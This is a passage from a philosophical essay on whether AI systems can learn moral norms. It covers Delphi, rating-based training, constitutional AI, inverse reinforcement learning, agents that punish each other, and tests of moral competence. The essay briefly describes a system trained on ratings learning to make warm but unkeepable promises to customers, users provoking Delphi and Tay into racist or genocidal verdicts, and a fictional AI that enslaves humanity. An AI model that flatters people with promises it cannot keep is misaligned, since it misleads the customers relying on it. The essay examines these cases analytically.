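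Railton replies that, in the case of language, the stimulus is less impoverished than linguists thought. Infants overhear a great deal of speech and begin forming expectations about its sounds within weeks of birth. He also argues that learning from failed expectations is more powerful than the word "association" suggests, because a learner can predict a structured world better by representing its structure. Infants must learn to pick speech out from other noise and divide it into units before an innate grammar could be of any use to them, and Railton thinks the same kind of learning could teach them much of the rest of language.

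The moral case is similar. Even with an innate rule against harm, a child would still have to learn that laughing at her friend's drawing harms him. If she can learn that from watching people, she may be able to learn the rule the same way. People everywhere also have a good deal of ordinary experience in common, including experience of what sort of person can be trusted, and this could lead them to similar judgements about trolley cases without a shared innate rule. Railton adds that moral judgement seems to rely on a brain network also used for memory, imagination and working out what others think, rather than on a special moral region, though he warns that it is too early for a definitive picture.

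Since he wrote this in 2020, language models have become fluent without anyone building a grammar into them. That is strong evidence that a general-purpose learner can extract grammar from examples. But these models train on far more text than any child hears, so they don't show that the amount a child hears would be enough. Some of the evidence about infants has weakened too. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of large studies by the ManyBabies consortium, which repeats well-known infant experiments in many laboratories at once. One of these studies, *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether infants pick up abstract patterns. The review lists it among the studies with null results or results opposite to the prediction.

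Learning moral norms also differs from learning a language in that a child hears examples of the sentences she has to learn to produce, but only sees what people do and has to infer what they may and may not do.

The nativists' most famous evidence has fared no better. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants in their first year preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who got in its way. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed data from 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. Of those who watched the helper and the hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. McMillan and colleagues caution that the hill scenario or testing during the pandemic may explain the result. *Eleven-Month-Old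 Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a more favourable result from an experiment that used a ball instead of a hill and measured where infants looked rather than what they reached for. Even a secure finding at that age would not show whether the preference is innate, because eleven-month-olds have had most of a year to learn it from watching people.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Railton also thinks infants start with some dispositions, such as curiosity and default cooperation, which experience then refines. He denies that they must also start with moral rules or concepts. The evidence so far doesn't show that innate moral rules or concepts are needed, but the evidence on the first year of life is too weak to rule them out.

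### What a machine would have to make up for

If some of the structure is innate, premise 3 is only partly true, and a machine with a child's experience might not learn what the child learns. The nursery example shows how this could happen. Suppose a child starts by giving the two rules about towers equal odds, while a machine starts by giving the broad rule eight times higher odds than the narrow one. After the same three scoldings, the child is 89% confident in the narrow rule and the machine is at 50%. Three more scoldings for active wrecking would bring the machine to 89% as well, so a learner with unhelpful starting odds can catch up if it gets more examples.

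More examples won't help a learner that never considers the right rule, or one that prefers a wrong rule that fits just as well. Adults scold only what they see, so every case the girl observed also fits the rule "don't wreck a tower while an adult is watching". Since this rule covers fewer cases than the narrow one, the calculation above would favour it. Children sometimes behave as if they had learned such a rule, as the ones with the stickers perhaps did. But most eventually learn that wrecking the tower is also wrong when nobody is looking. If they learn this because of an innate concern for other people, a machine without that concern could observe every scolding and still learn only to leave towers alone while an adult is watching.

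Developers could try to build in the missing part. Burr and Keeling discuss a proposal by Lake and colleagues to give machines "start-up software" for this kind of purpose. One can think of millions of years of evolution as a training period for human learners, and a machine needs some substitute for it. But psychologists haven't yet identified the structure that developers would need to build in.

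A machine might instead learn from people's moral judgements, which already reflect whatever people were born with. Given enough of these judgements, it could pick up the innate part along with the rest, without anyone having to separate the two. This is most promising if children are born with a way of classifying acts, because that classification affects what people say. It is less promising if they are born with a desire, such as wanting to hand the man his marker, because a system could learn to predict very accurately what people with that desire will do without having the desire itself.

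## How artificial systems learn norms from people and from each other

Written moral judgements are an obvious source for machines to learn from because there are so many of them. Developers have trained systems to predict these judgements and to produce answers that people rate highly. Other researchers have tried to infer people's values from their behaviour, or have let artificial agents learn rules by punishing one another. None of these systems has had quite the experience that Ruth had in the repair shop, but some come closer than others.

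### Predicting moral verdicts

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Visitors could describe an act and get a short verdict. For example, Delphi approved of "helping a friend" but not of "helping a friend spread fake news". Its developers first described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and Jiang, Hwang and colleagues gave a later account in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

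Delphi learned from 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly by educated white Americans doing paid online work. To build it, Jiang and colleagues started with a language model that already answered common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For instance, you have to know about live wires to see why a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin. They then gave the model one situation after another and adjusted its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it became more likely to give the same answer people had. They gave it no general principles. In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls had similarly proposed collecting many people's judgements about many cases and looking for the patterns behind them.

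Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training. When trained on only 0.1% of the training examples, it still reached 86.9%, so the underlying language model had probably learned much of what it needed from ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that added context to simple acts. When the context made people's judgements harsher or milder, Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction, and they matched the size of the shift in 74.5% of cases. A system that had only memorised a list of forbidden acts could not have done this. Delphi accepted killing a bear to save a child, for example, but not to please a child.

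Delphi also made mistakes that few people would make. According to the Carnegie Council, it called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Jiang and colleagues found that it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean. A person can work out that creating jobs doesn't justify genocide without having met the question before, but Delphi sometimes failed at questions like this. It performed well on the kinds of case it had trained on, but its mistakes suggest that its verdicts often didn't depend on the considerations that make an act right or wrong, so they count against its moral competence.

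The training data also didn't separate moral norms from conventions, a distinction that young children seem to understand. Jiang and colleagues included both together because they accept recent arguments that there is no coherent distinction between them. Delphi could therefore learn that people disapprove both of hitting a classmate and of wearing pyjamas to nursery, but its examples were not designed to teach it which of these a teacher could permit. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises Delphi on different grounds, arguing that a model which issues moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms, even if its developers mean only to describe what people think.

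General-purpose language models now do much of what Delphi did without a special collection of verdicts. Their training text is full of complaints, apologies, advice and gossip, and a model is better at predicting the next word of a complaint if it can predict what people complain about. On the Delphi test, GPT-3 scored 60.2% and GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, so much of its shortfall probably arose because the original prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer was expected. Delphi also had an advantage because it was trained on the collections that the test questions came from. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the best models of 2026, although Libert and colleagues' rewording experiments suggest that the gap between performance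 and competence remains.

### Ratings, corrections and written principles

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue an insult as readily as an apology. Developers therefore train it further on people's ratings. Suppose the repair shop's system drafts two replies to a customer whose bike isn't ready. One gives the real completion date, Tuesday, while the other apologises warmly and promises Saturday. A person picks the better reply. The developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies by how likely people are to pick them. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually also limit how far this training can move the language model from its earlier behaviour, because it might otherwise learn to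 produce strange replies that score well but are bad.

This training changes how the system behaves even when nobody is rating it. But a choice between two replies carries little information. The rater usually doesn't say why one is better, and he judges the reply, not what happens afterwards. If raters like the warm apology and never find out that the bike wasn't ready on Saturday either, the system will learn to make promises that the shop can't keep.

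Developers can make the reasons more explicit by writing a list of principles, often called a constitution. A model then judges which of two replies fits the principles better, and its choices replace some or all of the human ratings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version of this method constitutional AI. People can read the principles and argue about them, and developers can change one without collecting thousands of new ratings. However, the model must already understand the principles. A model can't follow "Don't make commitments that the shop can't keep" if it can't tell which of its replies are promises, and it learns to recognise promises mostly from text that people wrote. So a constitution mainly strengthens some of the norms already present in the model's training text, and it couldn't teach norms to a system that had never learned anything about human life.

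Delphi's developers tried simpler versions of both ideas. They first tested whether Delphi would agree that people have the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using statements that combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, but with about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. The developers then had at least three people check each of Delphi's answers to 78,131 questions from visitors to the public version, and correct the wrong ones. Delphi+, an improved model trained on these corrections, disagreed with 0.7% of the statements about rights.

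The corrections clearly helped, but more than half of the questions concerned gender, race or other social identities, and the test was about the rights of social groups. The test therefore measured improvement in roughly the area where people had supplied corrections. It doesn't show that Delphi+ became better at noticing unfairness in general, or at judging a broken promise.

To test written principles, Jiang and colleagues combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Their hybrid system splits a description into parts, gets a verdict on each part from Delphi and from the rules, and chooses the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Given "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi rated the "greater good" part positively, but the rule against killing counted strongly against the act, and the final verdict was negative. Accuracy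 rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions that people had used to make Delphi fail, but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Explicit rules seem to help most when someone describes an obviously terrible act in a misleading way, and to help less with everyday questions such as whether it is rude to ignore a friend's phone call.

In these experiments, the principles were used to check verdicts when the system answered, whereas a constitution shapes the model during training. In both cases, the people who write the principles depend on a model that has learned from examples to recognise which cases the principles cover.

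### Working out values from behaviour

Ruth worked out, partly from what her colleagues did and without being told, that a promise to a customer mattered more than a football match. Inverse reinforcement learning lets a machine do something similar. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward, a number measuring how good an outcome is, and learns the behaviour that earns the most of it. In the inverse version, the system starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it.

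Inferring people's values from their actions requires an assumption about how those values affect what they do. People don't always do what they value most, so researchers often assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), where β measures how reliably a person picks the more valuable action. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the action they value most.

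Suppose a mechanic can stay late on Friday to finish a customer's bike, which he values at 2, or go home, which he values at 1. If β is 1, the probability that he stays is exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. If β is 3, the probability is exp(6)/(exp(6) + exp(3)) ≈ 403/(403 + 20) ≈ 0.95.

An observer has to work backwards from his choices to his values. Suppose she sees him stay on 73 Fridays out of 100. If she assumes that β is 1, she will conclude that he values finishing the bike 1 unit more than going home. If she assumes that β is 3, she will conclude that the difference is only a third of a unit, because the odds depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. She can't tell from these Fridays alone whether he cares a lot and is easily distracted, or cares a little and is very consistent. She also can't tell whether he values the customer having the bike or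 the owner thinking well of him. She would learn more by watching what he does when the owner is on holiday.

Reward models for language models usually use the same rule, applied to two replies instead of two actions, with β set to 1. A reply that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. Learning from ratings is mathematically close to learning from behaviour, and both have the problem that a choice can have several explanations.

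In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to teach agents how altruistic different groups of people are. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. The player on the left of the kitchen had onions near the stove, while the one on the right had to walk much further for them. The left-hand player could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the two sides, but this took time away from cooking. Participants began on the left and didn't know that the other player was a computer program. It asked for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

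In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21 were larger than the averages, so people within each group also differed a lot. The White group was 78% female and the Latino group 52%, and Oliveira and colleagues note that gender may also have affected how people played. Culture may therefore not explain the whole difference.

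They then trained agents on 2,958 recordings of participants carrying an onion, 476 of which ended with the participant giving it away. The learned reward depended on 18 numbers describing the game, such as the agent's distance from the stove and whether the other player had an onion. At each step of training, the program estimated a reward, trained an agent to maximize it, compared how often the agent and the human players reached each situation in the game, and adjusted the reward to reduce the difference. The agent trained on Latino players learned to value sharing more, and this remained true when the researchers rearranged the onions and counters to make six new kitchens.

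In a harder test, each agent had to decide at every step whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers told it by hand to treat "the other agent has money" like "the other player has an onion". According to *Culturally-attuned AI*, the agent trained on Latino players valued the other agent having the resource at 0.27 and the one trained on White players valued it at 0.08, compared with 1 for having the resource itself. The first agent donated more often, but both tended to give when they had plenty and the other had run out. This fits how they were rewarded. An agent's reward depended on whether the other had any money, not how much, and running out itself carried a further penalty of 1. An agent that gave away its last unit would lose about 2 in that step, far more than the 0.27 or 0.08 it could gain.

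These agents didn't just repeat what people had done, since no participant had played the donation game. But they learned only a number for how much it was worth for someone else to have something, not the participants' reasons for passing onions. Some participants may have been generous, some may have thought the kitchen unfair, and some may simply have responded to a request. People with these different motives would behave differently if the other player stopped asking for help or if the kitchen became fair.

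Oliveira and colleagues did not have people play the donation game, so it is also unclear whether the two groups would differ in the same way with money. They suggest this as a next step. They cite a report that Maasai men behave differently in a trust game when it is presented in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If people's altruism depends this much on how they interpret a situation, an agent would need to learn from many situations before anyone could say it had learned their values.

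### Agents that punish one another

In the methods described so far, people provide the examples, but artificial agents can also learn rules from each other. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated world where agents looked for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so an agent that had eaten 20 berries before falling ill would have trouble working out which one had poisoned it.

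Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better in versions of the world where eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those who ate it. Punishment can follow an act almost at once, whereas the illness comes much later, so agents can connect the punishment with the right berry far more easily. A parent who shouts when a toddler reaches for a bottle of bleach helps in the same way, since the toddler doesn't have to discover what bleach does.

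Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, against eating a harmless berry. The group did better overall with this "silly rule", even though agents had to give up good food and punish each other for harmless acts. Köster and colleagues think this is because the agents got more practice at enforcing rules. With two kinds of forbidden act, agents have more chances to learn when to punish, and others learn sooner that breaking a taboo leads to punishment.

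The finding shows how artificial agents can come to follow and enforce a rule without copying people. But an agent that avoids both berries because others punish eating them doesn't need to know that one is poisonous, so a community of agents could follow its rules reliably without knowing which ones mattered. Children do seem to notice something like this difference between harmful and merely forbidden acts when they say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

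Agents can also settle on a rule without punishment if each does better by acting like the others. Imagine that repair shops' booking systems order parts from each other, and that seven in ten use one name for a part while three in ten use another. A newcomer will succeed 70% of the time with the common name and 30% of the time with the rare one, so it will learn the common name, which makes the majority larger for the next newcomer. This explains how conventions can spread from a small initial lead. It is less helpful with moral norms. Nobody would have reason to complain if every shop switched to the other name, but customers would if every shop began breaking its promises.

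Whether these agents have norms depends on what we count as a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses Cecilia Heyes's view that normative behaviour includes compliance, enforcement and commentary (expressing approval or disapproval). It mentions female fruit flies that watch other females choose mates and then prefer males of the same colour, which gives rise to local traditions. Few people would say that the flies have a moral norm about colour. Köster and colleagues' agents come closer to having norms because they also enforce their rules. But they don't criticise one another in words, and they can't argue that a punishment was unfair. A human community can discover that a rule is silly when somebody asks what it is for and nobody has a good answer.

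*Punish and Voice* reports that punishment increased human cooperation in a public-good game when people combined it with messages about the norm. In this game, each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone or keep the money and still benefit from other people's contributions. The researchers also built simulated agents whose tendency to cooperate depended partly on self-interest and partly on how strongly the norm stood out, which depended on what the agents observed. Because the researchers built in this sensitivity to norms, the simulation tests their explanation of human behaviour but isn't evidence that an agent would become sensitive to norms by itself.

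### Reading about social life and taking part in it

Ruth could have stayed at home and read ten years of the repair shop's emails instead of working there. She would have found broken promises, angry customers and apologies that did or didn't work, and she might have learned a great deal. Language models also learn from written records, but they are trained on far more text, about far more places.

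The emails would leave some things out, probably including how the mechanic's colleagues were short with him after the football match. They might also contain rules that the shop had since dropped. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes this second problem for systems trained on children's stories, which may reflect outdated parenting norms. Better records could fix some of this. A camera with a microphone would record the silence at lunch, and newer text would contain newer norms.

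A learner that only reads records can't try anything, and this is harder to make up for. *Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Gomila and Müller, 2012) describes data sets labelled by people as a form of social learning, but a passive one, while natural learners explore. In the nursery, a learner unsure whether the rule about towers also covered letting them fall could leave a wobbling one alone while an adult was watching. If the adult reliably commented on such things, one trial would be enough. A learner that only had records could find out only if some other child had done the same and somebody had written down what happened.

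A person who takes part also has to answer for what she does. If Ruth misses her Saturday shift and explains that there was a concert, her colleague may not accept the excuse. Ruth then learns that the excuse doesn't work, but she also has to face a colleague on Monday who trusts her less. The Overcooked experiment gives a small example of how treatment by others can change behaviour. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where half played with a program that gave them onions and half with one that never did. Those who received help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The artificial agents learned only from recordings of the first round, so nobody had ever helped them or refused to help them.

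Some machine ethicists conclude that a machine could come to share our values only by living among us in some embodied form. On this view, to internalise a value is to let it guide what one does even when nobody enforces it. A child at first depends on other people's approval. She acts, sees a smile or a frown, and gradually comes to feel uneasy about an act before anyone objects. Much of what she learns comes from tone of voice, posture and timing, which people can't fully put into words. A system that reads about such encounters can learn what people disapprove of, but their disapproval has no consequences for the system, so it doesn't influence how the system acts.

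The argument is plausible for children, and it explains why a machine could know a lot about promises without treating them as reasons. But it combines several requirements, and a learner could meet some without the others. A learner might act and receive responses without having a body, as Köster and colleagues' agents did in their simulated world. Training on ratings also gives a language model consequences of a sort, which reading alone doesn't, because a low score changes what the model is likely to do next. However, the rater isn't the person to whom the model made a promise and has no continuing relationship with it.

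People can also learn about norms without being personally involved. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* is about metanorms, the informal rules for enforcing other rules. It investigates whether people who watch others punish some violations can extract general rules and apply them to new violations. As its title indicates, people change how they punish after watching others. If people can learn something this subtle by observation, it is hard to argue that a machine must break each norm to learn it.

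The best reply is that taking part in a community and internalising a value don't reliably go together. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests judging how far someone has internalised a norm by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. Köster and colleagues' agents took part in their community, but some might have gone back to eating the harmless berry if the punishments had stopped. The agents in the altruism study learned entirely from recordings, yet they gave money away in a new setting where nobody rewarded or punished them for it, because the researchers had made the learned value part of each agent's own reward. So a machine can learn a stable tendency to benefit others just from recordings, provided someone builds it to act on what it infers.

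A defender of the embodied view might answer that this isn't internalisation, because the agents have no idea what it is like to need an onion. But that objection is about the agents' failure to understand or feel what others need, and making them take part would not by itself fix that. A body would help only if having one somehow produced the understanding or the feeling.

Taking part still has the advantage of showing a learner where its idea of a norm is wrong. But many AI products don't change their parameters during a conversation. If a customer complains about a broken promise, the shop's system can apologise, but it may give the next customer an equally impossible date. The owner could give the system a lasting record of its promises and of what people said when it broke them, and its developers could make later promises depend on that record. The system would then learn from the people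 it had let down, as Ruth did, without needing a body.

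## Ambiguous and unforeseen cases

According to premise 2, applying moral norms in unclear cases is a cognitive task that humans can do. Most of Ruth's cases at the repair shop are clear, but eventually she will face one that nobody there has faced before. Some philosophers think a machine would fail in such a case because it can only follow rules, and no rule covers the case.

### Where the rules run out

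Suppose the owner writes down what Ruth has learned as "Keep your promises to customers, except in an emergency". The word "emergency" is vague. A broken wrist is an emergency and a football match isn't, but a sick cat may or may not be, depending on how sick it is and who else could take it to the vet. The rule can also conflict with itself. If a mechanic has promised two customers the same Friday and has time for only one bike, he will break a promise whichever bike he mends. And the rule leaves out exceptions the owner never thought of. If the police tell the shop that a bike is stolen, Ruth shouldn't hand it over on Friday as promised, even though this isn't an emergency.

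The owner could add "or if the bike is stolen". But if the customer's ex-husband then phones to say that the bike is his, someone has to decide whether it counts as stolen. A longer list settles more cases, but someone still has to interpret the words in each new clause.

People can often judge a case without having a rule for it. For example, a man who already has his soup might walk to the front of a canteen queue of 20 people to ask for a spoon. He would be breaking the rule about queuing as most people would state it, yet few of those waiting would mind, although they would if he had gone to the front to buy the soup.

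One way to reach this verdict is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If each person takes 90 seconds to serve, the whole queue takes half an hour. Twenty requests for a spoon, at five seconds each, would add less than two minutes. Twenty people buying soup at the front would add another half hour, and soon nobody would bother to queue. The answer changes if the spoons are in a storeroom and fetching one takes two minutes. Twenty requests would then add 40 minutes, and people would expect the man to wait his turn.

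This reasoning resembles Kant's test for promises, and it has the well-known difficulty that the answer depends on how we describe the act. The man's act fails if we describe it as "going to the front" but passes if we describe it as "going to the front for something that takes five seconds". "Going to the front when your name is Gerald" also passes, because few people have that name. Asking "what if everyone did that?" helps people who can already tell that the five seconds are morally relevant and the name isn't, but it doesn't teach them to make that distinction.

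### Whether a machine needs a code

Morality is codifiable if someone could express it fully as a finite list of rules that can be applied without further judgement. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, deny that it is, and use this against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person directing them. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), sets out their argument roughly as follows:

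1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Many objections to such weapons concern faults that engineers might fix, such as poor targeting. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would also apply to every future machine.

They rely on philosophers such as John McDowell for the claim that moral judgement can't be codified. McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement involves general principles at all. He thinks a consideration that favours an act in one case may not do so in another. For example, Ruth's promise to do something is normally a reason for her to do it, but perhaps not if a customer frightened her into promising. Even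 philosophers who believe in moral principles often think that applying them takes judgement, in which case a list of principles couldn't supply that judgement.

Purves and colleagues say much less to defend the claim that a machine would need a code. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that developers can have a machine work out its own principles from many sample cases. Delphi's developers, for example, wrote exact instructions for adjusting its parameters after each verdict, but those instructions covered only arithmetic. Its verdicts on matters such as killing bears or ignoring a friend's phone call came from the examples.

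A defender might reply that a trained network is itself a finite set of instructions. If its verdicts were always sound, morality would be codifiable after all, so anyone who accepts McDowell's claim must expect the network to go wrong somewhere. But the evidence for his claim doesn't support such a broad reading. People keep finding counterexamples to written moral codes, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone could state morality in usable rules. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that any finite process could produce good moral judgements, since human brains are finite and produce some. One could insist that brains do something no computer can, but that would be a general argument about minds and machines, like Landgrebe and Smith's, and the difficulty of writing moral rules would add little to it.

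Purves and colleagues do not commit to one view of what moral judgement requires instead of a code. They mention consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together, and doubt that a programmed computer could have any of these. If moral judgement requires consciousness, a computer without it could not make moral judgements even if morality could be codified.

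Part of the argument is correct. Learned systems don't need a written moral code, but it doesn't follow that they will judge well in cases unlike those they learned from. Developers who give up written rules also lose a direct way to correct mistakes. If the owner's list produces a bad verdict about the stolen bike, he can find the faulty line and change it, but nobody can do this with the billions of numbers in a learned system.

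Purves and colleagues also object that a machine would not act for the right reasons. They accept that it might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that never responds to moral reasons but selects the wrong target only 5% of the time. The machine has better moral performance but no moral competence, and a civilian nearby would reasonably prefer it.

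That preference depends on someone having measured the 5% in conditions like those where the machine will operate. In an unforeseen case, nobody has made that measurement, and the best available evidence about how the machine will behave may be whether it has responded to the right considerations so far. So even people who care only about results have a reason to care about competence when cases are unclear.

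### How much freedom to give a machine

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that a machine must interpret any moral principle before it can apply it, so developers face a trilemma whichever principles they choose. They can fix the interpretation, let the machine choose among several, or have it learn one from human behaviour, and Arvan expects problems with all three.

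Fixed interpretations are too crude. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) discusses Stuart Russell's suggestion that machines should ignore anyone's preference that others suffer. If developers defined such preferences by behaviour that makes other people scream or weep, the machine would try to stop parents from sending misbehaving children to their rooms, and would have tried to stop the Allies from landing in Normandy.

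A machine that can choose how to interpret a norm might choose a terrible interpretation. In the film *I, Robot*, a computer that must not allow humans to come to harm concludes that it should enslave humanity to prevent wars. People abuse this freedom too. Someone watching an enemy drown may tell himself that he is just not helping, rather than killing anyone.

A machine that learns from people may copy their worst behaviour and perhaps exaggerate it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced racist and genocidal statements within a day of its release in 2016.

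Arvan also criticises GenEth, a program that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described in 2014. It generalises from ethicists' judgements about simple cases, such as whether an automated car should take control from the driver to avoid a bale of hay. GenEth agreed with five ethicists 88% of the time across 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan thinks the questions were too easy for this to be impressive. He adds that the percentage doesn't measure how bad the mistakes are, so a machine could agree with us in 99% of cases and still be a moral disaster if it did something monstrous in the rest.

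But he is too hard on fixed rules. Suppose 100 people ask the shop's AI system for a customer's home address, and two of them have a good reason. A system that judged each request correctly 95% of the time would give the address to about two people who should have it and about five who shouldn't. The owner would do better with a flat ban, unless refusing a good request was more than about two and a half times as bad as granting a bad one. Everyone can prefer the ban while knowing in advance that it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

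The evidence against learning is also dated. Tay was built to imitate conversation, and some users deliberately sent it abusive messages. Developers now train language models further on people's ratings and on written principles, so a model no longer simply reproduces whatever people say. Libert and colleagues' rewording experiments suggest that Arvan's worry about unpredictability has held up better.

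Arvan's own solution starts from how people decide how flexibly to interpret a rule. We imagine different pasts and futures, which he calls mental time-travel, and negotiate with each other over which interpretations are acceptable. When Ruth wonders whether a sick cat excuses her from a shift, she may imagine explaining it to her colleague on Monday. She can interpret the rule flexibly, but she has to be able to defend her interpretation. Arvan proposes giving machines this ability, along with a motive to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community accepts. In the earlier paper, he expected machines to become better at this than we are. By 2022 he was less hopeful, because a machine with a humanlike moral psychology would probably reproduce human moral failures.

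The proposal explains how Ruth handles cases that no rule covers. It also requires more than intelligence in the narrow sense, because a machine could predict exactly what the colleague would say on Monday without caring whether she accepted the excuse.

### Why right answers are not enough

If competence matters most where nobody has checked the answers, researchers need a way to test for it. Haas and colleagues proposed one in *Nature* in 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes the paper with help from co-author Joshua May. May accepts that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to the reasoning in the *New York Times* ethics column. He denies that this shows moral expertise, because the standard test questions, and experts' comments on them, may have been in the model's training text.

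Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that no model has been trained on, written so that the familiar answer is wrong. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. They also want researchers to ask each question in many versions, changing some details that matter morally and others that don't. For example, lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

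In the repair shop example, a tester could write four versions of the missed date, pairing each reason (the wrist or the football match) with each day (Thursday or Friday). A competent system should be more lenient about the wrist on both days, and the day should make no difference if nothing else about the promise changes. If the system excused the football match on Thursdays, its correct answer about the wrist would be less reassuring, and a tester who asked only one question, however hard, would miss this.

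Tests also need to vary the form of the question. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different and even opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. A person might do this occasionally, but a system that did it often would be responding to something other than the moral facts.

A tester who varies the details must still decide which ones matter, and communities disagree about some of them. Haas and colleagues suggest that particular cultures may need their own tests. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

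People are not perfectly consistent either. Many of Railton's students would divert the trolley but not push the man, and philosophers still argue over whether the difference between those cases justifies the different verdicts. A fair comparison would give people and models the same reworded cases, because a model could be inconsistent and still be more consistent than most people. Greater consistency wouldn't make the model competent, since it might apply the same mistaken principle every time.

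Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, think that today's best AI systems can reason well and reflect capably on moral questions, but that they lack what John Rawls called the two moral powers: a sense of justice, and the ability to form and pursue an idea of what makes a life worthwhile. This sets a demanding standard of stability, because people exercise these powers over a whole life, and a few minutes of good moral reasoning would not be enough to meet it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not expect the powers to appear by themselves as models improve, but think that developers may soon be able to build systems that have them. They also argue that neither power requires the ability to feel. If they are right, current systems lack a lasting and robust disposition, and a good answer to one hard case is poor evidence of one.

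### Finding the facts that matter

Most moral test questions contain little besides the morally relevant facts. A question about the repair shop would include the promise, the wrist and the apology, but leave out the weather and the price of brake pads. In the shop, Ruth has to pick out the relevant facts herself, such as a customer's mention of a race on Saturday in the middle of a long complaint about his gears.

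Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether this makes a difference. They used six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. Each model read 12 moral scenarios from earlier research, then listed the relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else it would want to know. Members of the public did the same. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

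Kilov and colleagues turned the choices into scores, with the human answers fixed at zero. A model with a score of s should win a comparison against the human answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 at picking out the relevant features, so it should win about 58% of the time. Three other models also did significantly better than the human answers, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks.

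The second experiment used 12 scenarios prepared from unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts left among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now scored −0.35 at picking out the relevant features, which means it would win about 41% of comparisons with human answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.21 and DeepSeek V3 scored −0.14, both also significantly worse than the human answers. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people. All six models still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a clear conclusion.

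So some models could reason about the relevant facts once they had them but were worse at finding them. That is a serious weakness in unclear cases, where finding the relevant fact is often the main difficulty. Someone who notices that the bike may be stolen hardly needs a theory of promising to see that she shouldn't hand it over.

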